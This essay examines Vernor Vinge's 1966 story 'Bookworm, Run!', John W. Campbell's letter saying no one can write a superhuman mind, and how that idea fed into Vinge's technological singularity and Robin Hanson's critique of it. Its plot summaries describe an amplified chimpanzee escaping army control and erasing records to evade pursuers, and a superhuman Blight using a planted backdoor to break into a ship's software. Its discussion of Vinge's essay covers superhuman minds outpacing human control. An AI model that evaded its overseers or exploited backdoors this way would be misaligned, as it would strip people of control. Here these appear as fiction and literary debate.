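# Vernor Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", John W. Campbell's rejection letter, and Vingean uncertainty

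## The story of a chimpanzee linked to a computer

"Bookworm, Run!" is a science fiction story by the American writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, which the magazine *Analog* printed in March 1966. Its hero is a chimpanzee who thinks with the help of a computer and runs from the US Army after learning every secret the government has. Vinge later recalled that *Analog*'s editor, John W. Campbell, turned down a similar story about a human, saying that nobody could write it. Writers now cite that anecdote as a source of two ideas. One is the technological singularity, Vinge's term for the point at which minds greater than human appear and extrapolation from the human past stops working. The other is "Vingean uncertainty", the state of someone who can foresee what a smarter agent will achieve but not how.

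Vinge (1944–2024) grew up in Michigan, took a doctorate in mathematics in 1971 and taught at San Diego State University from 1972, switching to computer science once he began using real computers. He retired in 2000 because he could find time to write only between semesters, according to a colleague quoted in *Vernor Vinge, innovative science fiction novelist, dies at 79* (Sandomir, 2024). His fiction won five Hugo Awards, the field's top prize. Campbell (1910–1971) had studied physics and become known as a writer before he took over the magazine, then called *Astounding*, in 1937. He ran it until he died. SF Encyclopedia's *Campbell, John W, Jr* credits him with doing more than anyone else to shape modern American science fiction, largely by giving ideas to writers such as Isaac Asimov. By the time he read Vinge's manuscript, his best years as an editor were long past and several of his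 leading authors had left.

The story is about intelligence amplification, the use of technology to raise the intelligence of a living mind rather than build a separate artificial one. Vinge abbreviated it to IA, the reverse of AI. As a teenager, he reasoned that since memory is the retrieval of information and machines can retrieve information, hardware should be able to extend human reason.

### How Vinge came to write it

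In his introduction to the story, which opens Barnes & Noble's preview of *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalls that in 1962, as a high school senior, he wanted to write about the first man with a direct link from mind to computer. He thought he might be the first author to do so, but later admitted he was wrong. He knew nothing technical about computers. In hindsight, he thought this was perhaps lucky, since knowing about the real machines of the day might have left him writing about punch cards.

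Vinge worked carefully on the background, borrowing from Randall Garrett's story "Damned If You Don't" the idea of a cheap fusion device that ruins the power companies and causes an economic depression. The plot also included experiments on chimpanzees before anyone tried the amplifier on the human hero. Vinge described the story at length to his younger sister, a tenth-grader, who told him it sounded pretty dull apart from the chimpanzee.

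He saw that she had a point. The chimpanzee's story also had an obvious ending, so he decided to write it first, become famous for it, and then write "the important story", which had a human hero. He never wrote that sequel. Campbell also liked the chimpanzee, enjoyed the references to Garrett, and eventually bought the story.

Vinge calls "Bookworm, Run!" the first story he wrote that sold, but "Apartness" was published nine months earlier, in the magazine *New Worlds* in June 1965. "Bookworm, Run!" is nearly twice as long, at 14,000 words by the count in Vinge's *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge* (1993).

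### Norman Simmons and his computer

The story is set in 1984, as Vinge imagined it when he was a teenager in the early 1960s. The US government has cut a maze of tunnels, called the Labyrinth, through four cubic miles of rock under two towns in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Thirty-one secret installations are scattered through the maze, and a single computer, Files Central, lists all their locations. It also stores everything else the government knows, and the Library of Congress takes up barely a tenth of its capacity.

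William Dunbar, a mathematician, works there with a chimpanzee named Norman Simmons. Surgeons have made Norman able to speak and have implanted communications equipment in him. A secret signal that passes through solid rock connects him to an optical computer in an empty tunnel. Dunbar's team programmed the computer to operate the way Norman's own mind does, so that brain and machine would work together as closely as the parts of one human brain. The link has to carry more than a billion bits a second. Some of Norman's thinking therefore happens in the tunnel, wherever his body is. With this link, Norman is a bright and lazy pupil with the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, who would rather read science fiction than study history.

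The machine was so hard to program that the team needed help from Files Central, and a copper cable connected the two computers for this work. Nobody cut the connection afterwards, and Norman found it.

The first clue is that he has been getting straight A's for six weeks while doing almost no schoolwork. The second is Files Central's daily figure for the information it has supplied, which used to be around 10¹⁰ bits. Over ten days it climbed past 10¹² and then to 10¹⁴, a ten-thousandfold increase that most of the technicians attributed to mechanical error. The total comes to almost 10¹⁵ bits (about 125 terabytes), which is everything in Files Central.

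Vinge distinguishes having information from understanding it. Dunbar explains to General Alvin Pederson, who commands the Labyrinth, that Norman has something like an enormous photographic memory. If Norman wonders about the make of a car, the answer comes to him within a tenth of a second. If he wonders what a differential equation is, he gets an explanation he cannot follow. To understand it, he has to work through the same preliminary material as any child, though he would do so much faster because he can choose among the explanations in different textbooks. Dunbar guesses that Norman could get from algebra well into calculus in a couple of hours. Pederson concludes that Norman grows more dangerous the longer he has the files.

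At first the memories are mostly a nuisance. When Norman glances at a parked vehicle, he recalls its maintenance manual. At a hidden door that needs a spoken password, he recalls a mathematical report on the theory of passwords and barely manages to find the right phrase.

### The escape

Norman runs away because much of what he has memorized carries the warning that unauthorized use is punishable by death, and he takes this literally. He packs his favorite books and a typewriter, talks his way through the coded doors and sets out for Canada. He steals a light aircraft, whose manual he knows by heart, but stalls it and comes down in a swamp. He then hitches a ride with a drunken truck driver, since an artificial block keeps him from fully realizing how unusual he is. In a tavern in Marquette, on Lake Superior, he jumps onto the bar to join an argument about economic policy.

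Even so, the Army has great trouble with Norman. Pederson searches Files Central for the location of Norman's computer, but Norman has erased the entry. The only blueprints of the Labyrinth are also in Files Central, and searching the tunnels without them would take years. Pederson has the cable cut, but by then Norman has his own copy of the files.

Norman's other feat is to infer, on a rooftop in Marquette with soldiers closing in, that Soviet spying must go deeper than the government believes. The files list only one Soviet spy in the region, Boris Kuchenko, who is hopeless at his job. Yet the new Soviet leaders are clever men who like backdoor victories, and their side is losing a civil war more badly than it should be if they were putting all their resources into it. Norman is proved right when, in Kuchenko's apartment, he finds Ivan Sliv, a first-rate agent who has been working at the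 nearby air base under a false name.

Norman plans to pose as a traitor, an idea he got from adventure novels, so that the spies will smuggle him to Canada and he can expose them. He drops the plan about a minute later, when he realizes that they will take his secrets or kill him. Soldiers accidentally rescue him when they fill the room with a nerve gas that makes people obey any order. The spies turn docile, but Norman keeps his will. He wonders why, and the answer amuses him: "Because I'm not all here!" The gas can affect only the part of his mind that is in the room.

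Norman cannot go much farther than fifteen miles from the Labyrinth and stay sane, because the signal delay would upset the coordination between his brain and the computer. Dunbar knows this. Norman could have found it out, but he never thought to ask. As he flees along a pier, his thoughts break up into missile coordinates, scraps of fiction and finally strings of digits, and he ends up crouched and frozen in front of a window. He wakes in the Labyrinth's medical ward with pneumonia, tuberculosis and polio, and reveals the location of his computer under a truth drug.

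The distance limit serves the plot more than the engineering. Light covers fifteen miles in about eighty microseconds, and a nerve impulse lasts roughly a millisecond, so the delay should hardly affect a brain. Without a handicap like this, Norman might well have escaped, and the story would have needed a different ending.

### Dunbar against Pederson

The last scene is an argument at Norman's bedside. Dunbar wants to amplify a human being next. He argues that nobody can now become skilled in more than two or three fields, so most of what people have learned will sit in storage, "waiting for insights and correlations that will never occur". A person joined to a computer could make those connections. Dunbar regards the escape as a fault in procedure, and says they can be more careful about how much information they give a human subject at the start.

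Pederson has opposed the project all along. During the hunt, when Dunbar remarked that the situation was really no one's fault, Pederson snapped that this was the trouble, because when nobody is to blame, the situation is beyond human control. Now he points out that in under six hours Norman broke out of the most secure post in America, eluded a large armed force and deduced a spy network that everyone else had missed. They caught him more or less by chance, and given time he would probably have worked out the distance limit too. If they put a man in Norman's place, the outcome would depend on choosing the right one. If they chose badly, they could beat him only by luck, because, as Pederson puts it, "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". Even slight instability in the man they picked could end with humanity dead or domesticated.

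Norman's case supports this only in part. Most of his successes come from knowing things, such as door codes and troop formations, that a human with the same files could have used as well or better. He outthinks everybody only about the spy network. His other plans are childish, and they fail as a child's would. Pederson's evidence is that Norman began as a chimpanzee and has been getting smarter as he gains command of the files. That is weak evidence for a forecast about the human race, but a fair reason to fear the next experiment. Dunbar, who has thought about the project far longer than Pederson, finds no reply.

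Before he can look for one, Pederson's aide calls. Interrogators have broken the blocks in Sliv's memory and learned that in caves under the Urals, the Soviets have wired a dog into a computer. Sliv has heard it talk. One of the Soviet leaders plans to use the technique on himself once the bugs are fixed.

Pederson now abandons the promise he made moments earlier, to see that nobody ever used Dunbar's technique on a human or any other creature. Four years before, he had watched attempts to suppress the fusion device fail, and he believes no invention can stay suppressed. He thinks disaster, in the form of a dictator with superhuman intelligence, is certain if he holds back but only probable if he goes ahead and gets there first. He decides to go ahead, and the story closes with his thought that the world would soon be "unimaginably different".

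Pederson's choice is hard to fault if those were his only two options, but he may have had others. The Soviet government in the story controls little more than the area around Moscow and some bases in the Urals, and hostile armies are advancing on the capital from both sides. Pederson never asks whether the Soviet project can survive the war or whether anyone could stop it. He also doesn't consider telling the other side what he has just told Dunbar. Vinge gives him a few seconds to decide and a strong sense of having been through all this before, which is believable enough in a general but makes the arms race seem more inevitable than the facts of the story require.

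### What Vinge left out, and how readers took it

Vinge dramatizes two dangers: people lose control of a mind they have amplified, and rivalry drives them to amplify more minds anyway. He does not show a superhuman mind from the inside. Readers can easily follow Norman's thoughts because he thinks like a boy, comparing himself to Tarzan and remembering things he did not try to recall. The story ends before the Soviet leader or the first amplified American appears, and it offers only Pederson's opinion of what everyone else would be unable to do.

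A later review on the site The Alexandrian describes the story as "Google plugged straight into their brain" and credits Vinge with already asking what happens when science creates a superhuman intellect, and with answering that the result is incomprehensible. Nobody in the story says that, and the closest it comes is the word "unimaginably" in the final line. The review is more convincing when it observes that Norman's peculiar limitations let Vinge avoid the incomprehensible part before he had fully developed the idea.

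Early opinion was mixed. Campbell included the story in *Analog 6*, his 1968 anthology from the magazine. Reviewing the book in the October 1968 *Galaxy*, Algis Budrys called "Bookworm, Run!" a collection of mismatched plot clichés but still memorable. He compared its hero to that of Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon", a man whose intelligence rises after an operation and then fades. Rich Horton, revisiting that issue in Black Gate's *Galaxy, October 1968*, says only that Budrys was not too impressed. The Cold War setting aged quickly, and Publishers Weekly's *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* counted the story among the "quite dated" ones in the 2001 collection. But Author Wars' *Bookworm, Run!* lists a 1994 reprint in *The Ascent of Wonder*, a large anthology on the evolution of hard science fiction, and Locus' obituary, *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024), names the story among his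 notable short works.

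## What Campbell refused, and whether a superhuman mind can be written

Vinge told the anecdote in a note after "Bookworm, Run!" in his 1987 and 2001 collections. In the 2001 version, which Barnes & Noble includes in its preview, he reminds readers that he never wrote the sequel, then adds, "Once I tried something similar." He says Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

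So Campbell refused a story that Vinge actually wrote. It resembled the unwritten sequel, though Vinge doesn't say how. Presumably its hero was a human of raised intelligence. Retellings tend to merge the two stories. In the blog post *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), Campbell turns down Vinge's original story about a superintelligent human, the one his sister had found dull. According to a page from the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of technology, Vinge only proposed a story. But Vinge says he tried one and was rejected, so Campbell probably had a manuscript.

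### The evidence for the letter

Vinge gives no title or date and quotes only the letter's opening. Campbell is unlikely to have written it before 1962, when Vinge made his plan. He died in 1971 without having had the chance to confirm or dispute Vinge's account, and no other witness has come forward.

Nobody seems to have published the letter either. An edition of Campbell's correspondence appeared in two volumes, in 1985 and 1993. Gorsch's (2004) selection from it, *Campbell on Heinlein*, has nothing addressed to Vinge, but Gorsch chose letters relevant to the novelist Robert Heinlein, so the absence proves little. Vinge gave his papers to UC Riverside's library in 2012. The catalogue entry, *Vernor Vinge papers*, describes a single box of material from 1984 to 2011, which is too late to include the letter.

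Vinge had good opportunities to tell the story again but didn't take them. When the journalist Jayme Lynn Blaschke asked him in 2003 how the singularity had affected his fiction, he described the constraint it put on him and ways around it, but didn't mention Campbell. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, when asked where the idea came from, he began with a conference panel in 1982.

The best support for the anecdote is a letter Campbell sent to another writer, Rog Phillips Graham, on January 10, 1962. He was returning a manuscript whose hero was a 5,000-year-old visitor from a civilization ten million years old. The letter, which closes with "Some stories can't be written … by human beings", gives three examples: the Second Coming, the story of a superman from the superman's viewpoint, and Earth as seen by a visitor from a far older culture. (By "superman" he meant any human or successor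 to humans with a superior mind.) Campbell thought the hero's answers about modern science sounded "phony as hell". The hero also lost his temper, which Campbell thought nobody would still be doing after five thousand years.

This is so close to the line Vinge quotes that it is hard to doubt he received something like it. It doesn't confirm the exact wording, which Vinge may have quoted from memory.

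### Campbell's rule and its exceptions

People who quote the anecdote usually stop at "Neither can anyone else". Vinge immediately goes on to say that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or deal with them as children or in disguise. He cites Wilmar Shiras's *Children of the Atom*, a novel about brilliant youngsters born after an atomic accident, as an example of the children, and Campbell's story "The Idealists" as an example of the disguise. He jokingly adds that a writer can also use a superman who has gone senile, as an episode of the television comedy *Quark* did, a possibility "that John never mentioned to me".

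The joke implies that Campbell did mention the others. If so, some of the moral was Campbell's own advice, perhaps from the part of the letter that Vinge doesn't quote, and the refusal was less absolute than its first two sentences suggest. In his letter to Graham, Campbell likewise rules out the superman's viewpoint, then recommends two stories that avoid it. In Norvell Page's "But Without Horns", the superman dominates everything that happens but never appears. In A. E. van Vogt's *Slan*, which Campbell serialized in 1940, the reader follows a hunted boy, Jommy Cross, who has yet to learn what he is.

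Campbell at first told van Vogt that *Slan* was impossible. In *Man Beyond Man*, the critic Alexei Panshin quotes Campbell's account from a letter to the writer E. E. Smith about twenty-five years later. Campbell recalled telling van Vogt that "you can't tell a superman story from the superman's viewpoint", with the exception "unless you're a superman". Campbell wrote that van Vogt then "pulled a beautiful trick" and proved him "100% wrong". The letter dates from the mid-1960s, perhaps within a year or two of Campbell telling Vinge that nobody could write his story.

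He was being generous to van Vogt, since *Slan* avoids the rule more than it breaks it. Campbell explained how to do this to Clifford Simak, another of his authors. A superhuman has to grow up, passing through one stage below the adult human level and another equal to it. An author can show the character during those stages and win the reader's trust and sympathy, which then carry over to the final stage, which we can't comprehend.

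### Thinking from the inside

Whether Campbell was right depends on what the author tries to depict: the superhuman mind's own point of view, its particular clever moves, the visible results, or the reactions of ordinary people. Campbell's objection applies to the first two, for somewhat different reasons.

Against the inner view, the argument runs like this:

1. A story told from inside a character has to set down the character's thinking.
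2. Authors can set down only thinking that they can do themselves.
3. A superhuman mind does some thinking that no human can do.
4. So the author will leave out the very thinking that makes the character superhuman.

The first premise is the weak one. Fiction rarely transcribes thought, even for human characters, and a novelist can write from a great composer's point of view without composing the symphony. The novelist reports that the thinking took place and gives some idea of how it felt. But Campbell also had an objection about the audience. He compared authors to blind men sent by other blind men to examine an elephant. Even if the men who were sent miraculously gained their sight, those who had sent them couldn't understand the report.

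Norman's thoughts are boyish, so they don't pose the difficulty of writing a superhuman mind. Even his one superior deduction, about the Soviet spies, comes to him as a hunch. He believes it "without any specific reason" and notices that heroes in stories get their ideas this way.

Daniel Keyes went further in "Flowers for Algernon" (1959). Charlie Gordon, a man with an IQ of 68, tells the story in his own progress reports, which begin full of misspellings, become fluent after an operation raises his intelligence, and finally deteriorate again. At his peak he surpasses the scientists who treated him. Keyes conveys that peak mostly by contrast, through the earlier reports and Charlie's impatience with his doctors. Charlie's great discovery is that artificially raised intelligence decays faster the more it has been raised. Keyes could write this without superhuman insight because he had invented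 the operation and could decide its effects.

Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) comes closest to the story Campbell ruled out. Its narrator, Leon Greco, receives a hormone treatment for brain damage and becomes more intelligent with every dose, and he narrates throughout. He designs a new language because existing ones can't express his thoughts, but Chiang prints none of it. A rival with the same enhancement destroys him with a single word. Greco understands how the word works, but Chiang tells the reader only its effect. The story convincingly describes what having such a mind might be like, but it leaves out any thinking that would have to exceed Chiang's own.

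Vinge reluctantly used a similar method in his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. In the prologue, which Vinge (1992) later released with his working notes attached, archaeologists wake an evil superhuman power, the Blight, in an archive five billion years old. The narrator warns at once that "even the omniscient viewpoint quails". Beside the passage that enters the Blight's mind, Vinge noted to himself, "I really don't want to have a Blight PoV -- too bad!" He makes each second as long as all the time before it. He says the Blight's feelings are both more and less than a human might feel, but proposes to "try emotions" anyway and lists elation, horror, frustration, suspicion and relief. Vinge openly gives the reader an approximate translation, which is probably as much as anyone could offer.

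### Moves cleverer than the author

The case against clever moves is simpler. If a character outwits everybody and the reader is to see how, the author has to think of the trick. The author is human, so the trick is one that a human can think of.

An author and a character work under different conditions. An author can spend months on what a character does in seconds, look things up, ask experts and throw away everything that fails. The author also chooses the problem and can start from the answer. A mystery writer decides who the murderer is and then plants the clues, which is much easier than identifying a murderer from clues someone else left.

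The prologue of *A Fire Upon the Deep* is a good example. Some of the humans flee in a frigate with most of its sensors shut down, so that the Blight cannot reach the ship's software. The Blight has only a communications laser, which it sweeps over the hull until it finds a sensor that reports faults in the star drive. The ship's computer has to heed that sensor if the jump is to work. The Blight uses it to reach a backdoor it planted earlier and gets aboard with milliseconds left, but that is too late to stop the doomed jump, and the frigate explodes.

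A good programmer could have devised this attack, and Vinge taught computer science. The chase takes seconds, but his dated notes on the prologue run from January to June 1991 and include queries from a consultant. In *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge says that such hidden comments made up about a quarter of the novel's manuscript. He also describes abandoning a whole early version of one of the two main plot lines because it was too weak. Readers don't see the discarded attempts, so the characters seem to get things right the first time.

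A superhuman mind this clever ought to win, which creates a new problem for Vinge. In one note he worries that readers will wonder why the Blight's fleet later fails to take over the heroes' ship in the same way. In another he reminds himself that the Blight must not find out that the thing it fears has escaped on a second vessel. In "Bookworm, Run!", the fifteen-mile limit likewise kept Norman from winning.

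These methods can take a character far beyond the author in speed, memory and reliability. A character who does in one second what a good specialist does in a month would outthink any unaided human, and a patient author can write that character's moves in full. The method fails where more time wouldn't help. Campbell asked Graham whether a child of eight can realistically imagine adult love, and an extra year of writing would do little for the child. Starting from the answer works only when somebody already knows the answer, or when the author can make it true by decree, as Keyes did. A novelist can declare that a genius has cured cancer, but can't provide a cure that works outside the story.

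The disagreement is ultimately about whether superhuman minds differ from ours in degree or in kind. Panshin argues that Campbell misread *Slan* on this point. Campbell imagined a final stage at which the superman passes out of reach, whereas van Vogt saw a rising curve, with Jommy Cross further along it than we are. On van Vogt's view, a writer who works hard can portray minds well above their own. If Campbell is right about the final stage, hard work lets a writer portray a superman only up to that stage. Neither man's fiction could settle the question, because an author who invents a superhuman mind also decides how strange it is.

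### Results and reactions

Neither argument applies to a superhuman mind's effects on the world. An author can describe a machine, or a man who is afraid of it, without knowing how the machine works. Vinge relied on this in much of his later fiction.

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people travel into the future inside "bobbles", where no time passes. The review *Murder in deep time* (2009) describes these as impenetrable mirrored spheres. The travelers come out after 2250 to find the cities in ruins and everyone else gone. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* recounts that one group of slightly amplified humans had learned to distill antimatter from the sun and build a time machine. Only two years later, a slightly more advanced population found such projects boring. Their boredom neatly suggests a large gap in intelligence without Vinge having to write a single superhuman thought. Two characters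 guess that humanity turned into something greater and left, but Vinge never confirms it. The main plot follows an ordinary detective investigating a murder.

For *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Vinge invented the Zones of Thought, regions of the galaxy with different limits on what minds and machines can do. Superhuman intelligence is impossible in some of them, so characters with human-level minds can have adventures there. He told Lightspeed that the Zones were his attempt to get around the limits that the singularity seemed to impose on science fiction writers, and he cheerfully called the assumption behind them magical. He told Blaschke that another way out was a disaster big enough to set technology back to a level a writer can describe. He had also noticed that other authors forcibly kept the superhuman minds in their stories offstage.

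The novel also has a go-between, Pham Nuwen, who carries fragments of a dead superhuman Power in his head. Vinge says this gave him "a direct witness" to the nature of the Powers. Hours in a trance may bring Pham an instant of thought at their level, but he can't remember it afterwards, so Vinge doesn't have to write it.

Vinge did not always follow his own moral. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* points out that his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), and his novella "True Names" both have characters of enhanced intelligence who conquer their worlds or threaten to. He also admired Charles Stross's *Accelerando*, which runs from about the 2010s to the 2070s. He told Lightspeed that it was probably the most courageous walk into the singularity that anyone had written, but added that by the time the book reached the 2070s, even Stross no longer seriously claimed that the real singularity would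 look like that.

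## From a writer's limit to the technological singularity

In his note, which Barnes & Noble reprints, Vinge says the story and its lesson were important to him because he had tried a simple extrapolation of technology and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Writers face this problem whenever they imagine minds greater than our own. Once such minds exist, he continues, human history will have reached "a kind of singularity", where extrapolation breaks down and the world passes beyond our understanding.

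Campbell had objected to a character. To extend his objection to the whole world, Vinge has to assume that people will create superhuman minds, that those minds will then drive events, and that lesser minds cannot model what they do. If all of this is true, nobody can project the future from the human past, because the past contains nothing like the minds that will be making the decisions. Novelists also lose their usual workaround. They can keep a single superman offstage and describe everyone else, but when supermen run the world, almost everything in it is the supermen's work.

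### From one character to a whole world

Vinge (1993) defends these assumptions most fully in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research center. He wrote that superhuman minds might arise through computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, or biology. He said he would be surprised if they arose before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't think governments could prevent this, because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets there first. General Pederson reasons the same way when he hears about the Soviet dog.

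Vinge argued that these minds would drive events because of their speed. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. Minds that ran such simulations faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left the animals, and they could create even better minds. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford doubted that they could break away so completely, because they would still depend on the rest of us for physical necessities. Vinge replied that they would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

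The assumption about modelling is the one that resembles Campbell's rule, and it depends on a distinction Vinge makes between two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours that runs faster. Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers and would surely find a way out, since a year of his time takes about half a minute of theirs. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which Vinge illustrates by imagining a dog's mind sped up: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" A fast human mind might constantly surprise us, but we could understand each surprise if we had time to study it. So the claim that the world would pass beyond our understanding depends on strong superhumanity, which Vinge admits is hard to describe.

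Vinge's favorite comparison used Mark Twain. In the afterword he says that someone as bright as Twain could predict television, but a dog never could. Twain came close in an 1898 story, in which he imagined a "telelectroscope" that showed people distant events over the telephone network. In his interview with Lightspeed, Vinge instead imagines bringing Twain to the twenty-first century in a time machine. He says Twain would catch up in a day or two and probably enjoy himself, but nobody could explain our world to a goldfish.

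The goldfish comparison is a much stronger claim than the dog comparison. Most people in Twain's day failed to predict television, but they would have understood it if someone had shown them a set. A goldfish would not understand even if someone who already knew the answer tried to teach it. Extrapolation breaks down when we can't foresee the future, even if we could understand that future once it was shown to us. Vinge often wrote as if unforeseeable and incomprehensible futures were the same.

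Vinge found evidence for his view in his own trade. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that writers of hard science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their grandest fantasies millions of years ahead. Now even their most careful extrapolations soon reached a point beyond which they could not predict, and even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to a posthuman age. Vinge told Blaschke that this was sad, because he loved stories on the scale of Olaf Stapledon's, but neither he nor his audience was posthuman.

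This is good evidence that such novels are hard to write, but weaker evidence about the future. A novelist needs people, incidents and conversations, and readers who can follow them. A forecaster may only want to know whether humans will survive, or who will control the resources, but has to be right, whereas the novelist can make things up. So a failure to write the novel doesn't show whether anyone could make the forecast.

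### The sentence is older than the anecdote

Vinge published the idea of the singularity before he published his account of Campbell's letter, although the afterword gives the impression that he received the letter, learned its lesson and then arrived at the singularity.

Vinge believed he first used the term "singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's annual meeting at Carnegie Mellon University. He told Lightspeed that the AI researcher Marvin Minsky was involved and that the science fiction writers Robert Sheckley and James Hogan were on the panel. Vinge said that human-level AI would shake the world, but that events after superhuman AI would be fundamentally unintelligible. The word probably occurred to him while he was speaking. He was thinking of black holes, from which one can get only a few types of information.

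Vinge followed this with an opinion column in *Omni* in January 1983, which he calls "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He predicted that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that when this happened human history would have reached "a kind of singularity". He reused that sentence in the afterword, published in 1987 in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*.

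In *Omni*, Vinge compared the singularity to the center of a black hole, which nobody can see into, and predicted that the world would pass "far beyond our understanding". The afterword drops both the black hole and the word "far". It describes the singularity as a place where "new models must be applied", which suggests that such models might be found. In *Omni* he had also complained that a story set more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible, and the afterword replaces that complaint with Twain and the dog.

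In the *Omni* passage, the singularity already haunts science fiction writers, so a limit on writers was part of the idea from its first appearance in print. But the passage doesn't mention Campbell. No telling of the anecdote from before 1987 has turned up, and Vinge left it out again in his 1993 essay, when he traced the history of the idea. That essay's source list, reposted in *Bibliography of the Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), does include "Bookworm, Run!"

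The letter may still have influenced Vinge, who could have remembered it for fifteen years or more before he spoke at Carnegie Mellon. But when he finally connected it to the singularity, he was writing a note to accompany this story, and it would have been natural to look for a link to the idea that had since come to occupy him.

### What Campbell could have contributed

Whether the letter is an origin depends on whether we mean the origin of the word "singularity", of the idea of runaway machine intelligence, or of the idea that we can't know what comes afterwards.

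The word "singularity" did not come from Campbell. Nothing Vinge quotes from him resembles it, and the mathematician John von Neumann had used it by the 1950s. In a tribute to von Neumann published in 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge credited von Neumann with this use, but thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. For Vinge, superhuman minds were essential to the singularity, and without them, he thought, we would just get a glut of technology.

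The idea of runaway machine improvement comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which would cause an "intelligence explosion". Vinge told Blaschke that he had discovered this paper and that Good does "a very clear-cut job with these ideas".

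"Bookworm, Run!" contains a hint of the same idea. In the last scene, Pederson compares Dunbar's work with the fusion device that wrecked the economy. He thinks fusion will eventually break up cities and central power, but Dunbar's invention means "an increased capability for invention". Vinge wrote that line in a story Campbell accepted, so he probably didn't need a rejection letter to learn the idea.

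Vinge claimed little originality for these ideas. At the end of the 2001 version of the afterword, he wrote that he had come to see his 1960s thinking as a product of ideas already circulating, and he named Good, J. C. R. Licklider and W. Ross Ashby as sources. Ashby, a British psychiatrist who worked on the theory of control systems, had written about amplifying intelligence in 1956. Licklider, an American psychologist, published a paper called "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960. Dunbar calls his own project "human-computer symbiosis", so Vinge had picked up at least the phrase. Other fiction writers had similar ideas. Vinge's slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) list Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" beside his own story as an example of intelligence amplification. The magazine *If* printed Anderson's story in March 1962, the year Vinge was planning his.

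Campbell has a better claim than von Neumann or Good to be the source of the idea that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable. According to Ulam, von Neumann said that human affairs as we know them could not continue, which is different from saying that nobody could understand what replaced them. Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Vinge thought Good had captured the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Vinge added the claim that people could not foresee what came after, and Campbell had told him when he was a young writer that no human author could portray a superhuman mind.

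Even so, Vinge may have had the thought already. Pederson says in the story that people can't outthink something smarter than they are, and the last line describes the world becoming "unimaginably different". Vinge probably wrote both before the rejection, since the story Campbell rejected was similar to the planned sequel. He told Lightspeed that the notion of an unintelligible future was probably "lurking out there too" by the time he spoke on the 1982 panel, and that his only special contribution there was the term. He told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress run into this problem mostly on their own. The letter may well have made the problem vivid for him, and he says the lesson mattered. That would make Campbell an influence on how Vinge thought about unknowability, but not the source of the singularity.

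### Is the future really unknowable?

Vinge made his strongest claim of unknowability in *Singular Visionary*, an interview with Kelly (1995), where he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, the economist Robin Hanson set out to test this claim. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. In September 1998 they all joined an open discussion on the email list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

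Hanson's own comment disputed the goldfish comparison. He argued that goldfish don't understand us because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas humans can, and have general languages for describing minds very different from ours. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson thought the future would get gradually harder to foresee with distance, as usual, without a point beyond which we could foresee nothing. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, added that even insects have a rough but useful model of humans. A butterfly knows nothing of our society, but it correctly treats us as something to avoid.

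Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He restated his view in a milder form: superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favored the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's. Most of the mind's work would go on below awareness, so the creature would seem a lot like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge had managed to write a similar character in the 1960s. On the rooftop in Marquette, Norman Simmons knows that the Soviets are up to something but can't say why.

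Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that he did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge "for some reason still likes to use that word". Hanson then turned to timing. He wrote that most people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, whereas Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, then said that his idea left the form of the posthuman world "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson gave up, complaining that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when we get superhumans.

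Vinge didn't keep to the milder wording. In 2003 he told Blaschke that the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. He had never given up that intuition, but he had not found an argument for it.

The best defense against Hanson is that understanding something once it has been explained is easier than predicting it, which forecasters must do without an explanation. Twain could have understood the internet in an afternoon if someone had explained it to him, but the same general intelligence wouldn't have let him predict it in any detail. This supports the claim that superhuman minds would make the future harder to foresee. It doesn't support the goldfish comparison, which implies that we couldn't understand that future even if someone explained it to us.

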